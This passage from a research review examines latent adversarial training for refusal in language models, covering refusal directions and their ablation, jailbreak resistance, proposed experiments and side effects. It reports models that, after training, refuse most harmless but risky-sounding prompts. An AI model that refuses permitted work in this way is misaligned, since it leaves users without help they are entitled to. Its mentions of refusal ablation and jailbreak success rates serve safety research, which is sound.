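| Decodability in new wordings and languages | None found | Probes on standard requests (Merchan and colleagues); answers in five languages for the related DeepRefusal (Xie and colleagues) | None found |
| Causal use | Refusal ablation (Abbas and colleagues, Yu and colleagues) | Refusal ablation (Yu and colleagues) | Refusal ablation (Abbas and colleagues, Yu and colleagues) |
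| Selectivity | None found | None found | No reliable difference (Elimadi) |
| Sparse decomposition | None found | None found | Slightly lower error, fewer features (Elimadi) |
| Circuit size | None found | None found | Smaller only at high faithfulness (Elimadi) |
| Naming and prediction | None found | None found | None found |
| Match with human judgements | None found | None found | None found |

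The last column includes both chat models fine-tuned to refuse and a small model that never learned to refuse, so no single model underwent most of the tests.

The missing experiment would start with the matched copies proposed earlier, in which one chat model is trained with LAT, random perturbations or no perturbations. It would add copies trained with ReFAT and with embedding-space attacks. Researchers would adjust the training so that all the copies refused harmful requests at similar rates, and likewise for harmless requests. Otherwise, a difference in general caution could be mistaken for a difference in concepts.

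Researchers would train two more copies to check the tests themselves. They would train one to refuse any request containing a word from a fixed list, and use LAT to make that behaviour robust. They would train the other with the method of Li, Teng and colleagues, so that its internal representations match human judgements. A test that could not distinguish these two copies would not be useful for judging the others.

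The test requests should vary harm and vocabulary independently. For example, half could mention toxic chemicals and the other half could not mention them, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests in each half. Researchers would find each model's refusal direction using other requests, then measure the average score of each of the four groups along it. The numbers below are invented.

| Signal | Harmful, chemicals | Harmless, chemicals | Harmful, no chemicals | Harmless, no chemicals |
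|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks chemical names | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Tracks harm | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.1 |

The effect of harm is the average difference in score between harmful and harmless requests with the same vocabulary. It is 0.2 for the first signal and 3.5 for the second. The effect of vocabulary, calculated the same way, is 3.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second. In a careless test, the only harmful requests might be ones that mention chemicals, and both signals give the same score to such a request.

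One group of people would then see requests with high and low scores along a model's refusal direction and describe the difference. A second group would use those descriptions to predict the scores of new requests with different vocabulary. The baseline would be predictions made from descriptions shuffled between directions. Using the refusal direction itself avoids relying on an SAE. Researchers would also ablate the direction in each set of requests to check that the model uses it.

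If LAT only strengthens the existing signal, the effects of harm and vocabulary should grow by the same factor, and people should predict the scores no better than before. If LAT makes the signal more concept-like, the effect of harm should grow relative to that of vocabulary, and by more than it does with random perturbations. Refusals should also improve in languages absent from the fine-tuning data. In the six rarest languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, ordinary chat models refused harmful requests about 34 percentage points more often than harmless ones. That gap should widen if LAT gives the model a better concept of harm. If LAT only makes the model more cautious, it would refuse more requests of both kinds.

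## Side effects: what changes outside the targeted behaviour

LAT's side effects can include greater caution, a loss of general ability, and changes in how the model processes text internally that barely affect its benchmark scores. The internal changes are the most relevant to representations, but researchers report ability and over-refusal scores far more often.

### General ability

The earliest measurements found small losses. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with targeted LAT, its MMLU score fell from 0.638 to 0.613, while ordinary refusal training left it at 0.639. The drop is more than twice its standard error, so the perturbations probably caused it. This training perturbed the embeddings and the hidden layers together. On Llama-2, the researchers also tested embedding-space training alone, which lowered the MT-Bench score from 0.633 to 0.622. Adding LAT lowered it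 further, to 0.586.

Yu and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-3-8B. The last column shows how often each model answered harmless requests that sound risky.

| Model | MT-Bench | MMLU | Risky-sounding requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.24 | 65.9 | 97.2% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 6.85 | 65.0 | 96.4% |
| Embedding-space training | 6.94 | 65.0 | 96.6% |
| Targeted LAT | 6.54 | 63.8 | 98.0% |
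| ReFAT | 6.98 | 65.2 | 97.6% |

ReFAT scored slightly higher than ordinary refusal training on the same data, so training under ablation did not measurably reduce ability. The LAT model did worst on both ability tests, but it was trained on different data.

LAT's effect on general performance also depends on the task. In the backdoor experiments, adding LAT to preference training lowered MMLU by at most one percentage point in nine of ten comparisons and by 2.3 points in the other. In the unlearning experiments, adding LAT to RMU lowered the model's score on AGIEval, a set of exam questions, from 0.358 to 0.337. Adding it to gradient ascent raised the score from 0.302 to 0.321, still well below the original model's 0.395.

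### What the benign-data term protects

These losses would probably be larger without the benign-data term, which preserves the model's answers to ordinary requests. Sheshadri and colleagues used general conversations from the UltraChat dataset for this term in their refusal experiments.

Suppose the original model begins its reply to a harmless question with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Certainly" 40% of the time, and the example answer begins with "Certainly". The supervised version of the term gives a loss of −log 0.4, or about 0.92, which pushes the model away from "Sure" even though neither opening is better. The KL version compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model, so its loss is zero until they differ. If refusal training moves 30% of the probability to "Sorry" and shrinks the other two in proportion, the KL loss rises to −log 0.7, or about 0.36, and pushes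 the model back towards its original probabilities.

This may explain why Sheshadri and colleagues found that the KL version preserved ability better, although their tables do not compare the two versions on the same model. Coalson and Hong get a similar benefit by having the original model write all the training answers, including the refusals.

Neither version directly protects the model's behaviour on requests unlike those in the benign data. Both also leave benign requests unperturbed, so the model sees perturbed activations only on requests it should refuse. It could lower the loss by learning to refuse whenever its activations are unusual. This might help explain why Sharma and Trivedi's LAT model kept refusing when they replaced its activations with those of the pretrained model. ReFAT has the same gap, because it never ablates the refusal direction on harmless requests. Perturbing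 some harmless requests too would remove this shortcut.

### Larger losses in later tests

Two 2026 studies that used LAT as a baseline found much greater damage. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* applied LAT to four models. Its training objective, as printed, has no term for benign data. The table gives scores before and after LAT. Safety measures resistance to 12 jailbreaks, and IFEval tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

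| Model | Safety | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 56.8 → 56.7 | 65.7 → 44.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 72.3 → 70.5 | 81.1 → 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 68.2 → 58.7 | 84.5 → 17.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 80.2 → 76.5 |

Gemma-2-9B kept almost all of its MMLU score but lost most of its ability to follow instructions. Its IFEval score was only 25.7, within the range of 20 to 35 that it scored under three other defences that left it writing almost no fluent text. MMLU usually only requires choosing one of four letters, so a model can do well on it while refusing ordinary requests or answering them badly.

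The fluency scores help distinguish these explanations, although the judge rated only replies to harmful requests. Gemma-2-9B still scored 86.1 out of 100, so it could write coherent refusals. If it also refused ordinary requests, that would explain its low IFEval score. Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.6, which suggests LAT had damaged its writing more generally. Qwen-2.5-7B lost little, but its safety also improved the least.

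The other study, *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026), found that LAT lowered Llama-3's MMLU score only from 0.630 to 0.613, but lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0.754 to 0.458. On Llama-2, MT-Bench fell from 0.632 to 0.189, far below the 0.586 that Sheshadri and colleagues measured. Le and colleagues do not explain the difference, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation.

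A large drop in a model's mathematics score can reflect a change in how it presents its answers rather than worse arithmetic. Merchan and colleagues used two programs to score the same 1,319 GSM8K answers from Llama-3.2-1B before ReFAT training. The program that required a fixed answer format marked 430 as correct, and the more flexible one marked 577. After three epochs of ReFAT, both scores fell, but the strict score fell further, so part of the loss came from a change in how the model presented its answers.

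### Harmless requests that sound harmful

In Yu and colleagues' table, all five models answered at least 96% of the risky-sounding requests. The test used only 100 prompts from the XSTest dataset, so the gap between LAT and ReFAT is less than one request. ReFAT's training also included 150 other prompts from the same dataset. On Mistral-7B, the rate fell from 92.4% to 88.4% after either ReFAT or ordinary refusal training, which suggests that the refusal data, rather than ablation, caused the drop.

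The result is very different on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts selected because aligned models often refuse them. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* that Qwen3-8B refused 53% of these prompts before further training and 99% after targeted LAT. In tests described earlier, Sharma and Trivedi's small version of LAT also sharply reduced answers to risky-sounding prompts, and ReFAT made Llama-3.2-1B refuse more harmless requests.

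If LAT had made Qwen3-8B's refusals track harm more closely, the model should have refused fewer of these prompts. Its 99% refusal rate is evidence that this did not happen. The model may still represent the difference between a dangerous request and one that only sounds dangerous, but that difference no longer has much influence on whether it answers.

### Invalid responses after early ablation

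Abbas and colleagues found a possible sign of internal change that ordinary benchmarks would miss. In addition to their main experiment on Llama-2, they computed a refusal direction at each layer and ablated it at that layer. In the LAT model, ablation at layers 2 to 4 produced an unusually high number of invalid responses. *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal*, a post about the same experiments, includes a comment reporting that at layer 4 about 7% of responses were refusals, 25% were invalid and the rest were valid answers. At layers 2 and 3, all were invalid.

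Abbas and colleagues suggest that LAT's perturbations at layer 4 may explain the anomaly there, but they have no explanation for layers 2 and 3. They report no such anomaly in the model trained against an embedding-space adversary, which acted even earlier in the network, so early perturbation alone is not enough to cause it.

The early layers may have learned to produce larger activations. The loss under attack depends on f(x) + δ, so a perturbation of fixed size has less effect if f(x) grows. Suppose that after this growth, harmless requests average 50 along the estimated refusal direction and harmful ones average 52. The difference is only 2, but ablation removes the whole component of about 50, which could push the activation far outside its normal range.

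One could test this explanation by repeating the ablation with Yu and colleagues' correction, which replaces the removed component with the harmless average. If the responses became valid, the damage came from removing a component that all requests share. If they stayed invalid, the early layers might use the direction for something else the model needs. Measuring the length of the activations at each layer would also show whether they had grown. So far, the anomaly comes from one LAT model, for which Abbas and colleagues report no general ability scores.

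### Training on personality statements

Some side effects are beneficial. Merzouk and colleagues applied targeted LAT to 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". They trained the model to reply "I do not agree with this statement" while the adversary pushed it to agree. They trained only an adapter and used no benign-data term. After 30 steps, Qwen3-8B gave almost no harmful answers to direct requests or to five kinds of jailbreak, even though the training data contained no harmful requests.

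The effect also appeared in Mistral-7B, which has had less safety training. After eight steps, GCG suffix attacks succeeded 3% of the time, down from 78%, and direct requests succeeded 33% of the time, down from 79%.

Merzouk and colleagues tested whether the model had learned to refuse simply because the instructions accompanying the statements allowed it to decline a question by saying "I'm sorry, I cannot comply with that request". When they removed this sentence and retrained Qwen3-8B, direct requests still succeeded only 4% of the time. However, the statements are more closely related to harm than the method's description suggests, since the questionnaire items include "I take advantage of others" and "I get back at others".

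Other controls give mixed evidence on whether the traits themselves matter. In an earlier version of the experiment, Le and colleagues trained Llama-3 on 45 desirable and 21 undesirable statements. The success rate of TAP, a jailbreak that rewrites prompts, fell from 26% to 6%. When they reversed the desired answers, the success rate rose to 38%. If training of this kind produced refusals regardless of the traits, reversing the answers should also have lowered the rate.

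Merzouk and colleagues, however, found that enough training on reversed answers, randomly shuffled answers or statements about unrelated traits such as artistic interests could make Qwen3-8B safer. These variants damaged its general ability much more. The content of the statements therefore affects how much general ability the model loses as it becomes safer, but enough training on almost any of them can reduce harmful answers, perhaps because a damaged model is also worse at giving harmful instructions.

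The results on harmless prompts are also inconclusive. Qwen3-8B refused 53% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts before training on the statements and 66% after. Merzouk and colleagues argue that a general shift toward refusing would have produced a larger increase. But if most jailbroken requests were already close to being refused, a modest shift could stop them while affecting fewer harmless prompts. The amount of over-refusal clearly varies between setups, since Le and colleagues had reported refusal rates on the same benchmark of 97.3% for their version and 99.6% for standard LAT.

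A useful baseline would be to add the refusal direction to the original Qwen3-8B, increasing its strength until harmful answers became as rare as after the personality training, and then compare how often the two models refuse harmless prompts. If the rates matched, a general shift toward refusing would be enough to explain the result. Merzouk and colleagues propose comparing the direction the model uses to disagree with its refusal direction, but have not done so.

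Perturbations at layers 8 to 16 reduced harmful answers the most, which Merzouk and colleagues consider consistent with abstract traits in the middle of the network. But refusal directions are also often most effective at middle layers, including layer 14 in Abbas and colleagues' experiments, so depth alone doesn't show whether the method acts on a broad trait representation or on refusal. A broad trait representation should also affect behaviour unrelated to refusal. For example, a model trained to reject "I leave things unfinished" should become more likely to complete long tasks, but neither study tested this.

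### Why stable scores do not show stable representations

Two models can give exactly the same answers with different activations. If R rotates the activation space and R⁻¹ reverses the rotation, then

g(R⁻¹(R f(x))) = g(f(x))

Training could rotate the output of the early layers and adjust the later layers to match. Every benchmark score would stay the same, but a linear probe trained on the original model might fail. No information would be lost, so a newly trained linear probe would work as well as the old one did on the original model.

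Benchmarks can also miss real losses. If a model's probability for the correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and the three wrong answers rise to 0.2 each, it still gets the question right. Average scores can hide changes on individual questions. A drop of one percentage point on 1,000 questions could mean that the model lost ten correct answers, or that it lost 110 and gained 100. No benchmark covers every ability. After Mistral-7B trained on the personality statements, its MMLU score stayed at 0.61, but its score on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, fell from 0.68 to 0.59. Elimadi's robust GPT-2 similarly kept its accuracy on names but got worse at identifying which year comes later.

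A more sensitive comparison would record how often individual answers change and how far the model's next-token probabilities move on text outside the benign dataset. Merchan and colleagues report a measure of the second kind for their ablation attacks: KL divergence on harmless prompts. Researchers could also compare internal representations by training probes for properties unrelated to safety, such as grammar or topic, on the original and the LAT model. Comparing SAE features would require the same controls as in Chopra's comparison, where ordinary fine-tuning changed the features much more than it changed the activations.

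Researchers could include ordinary text in the stitching experiment proposed earlier and measure how much prediction error increases. They could also add random perturbations of increasing size at each layer while both models process such text. If the LAT model failed at smaller perturbations than the original at layers 2 to 4, the invalid responses would reflect a general fragility there, and not just the specific direction that Abbas and colleagues removed.
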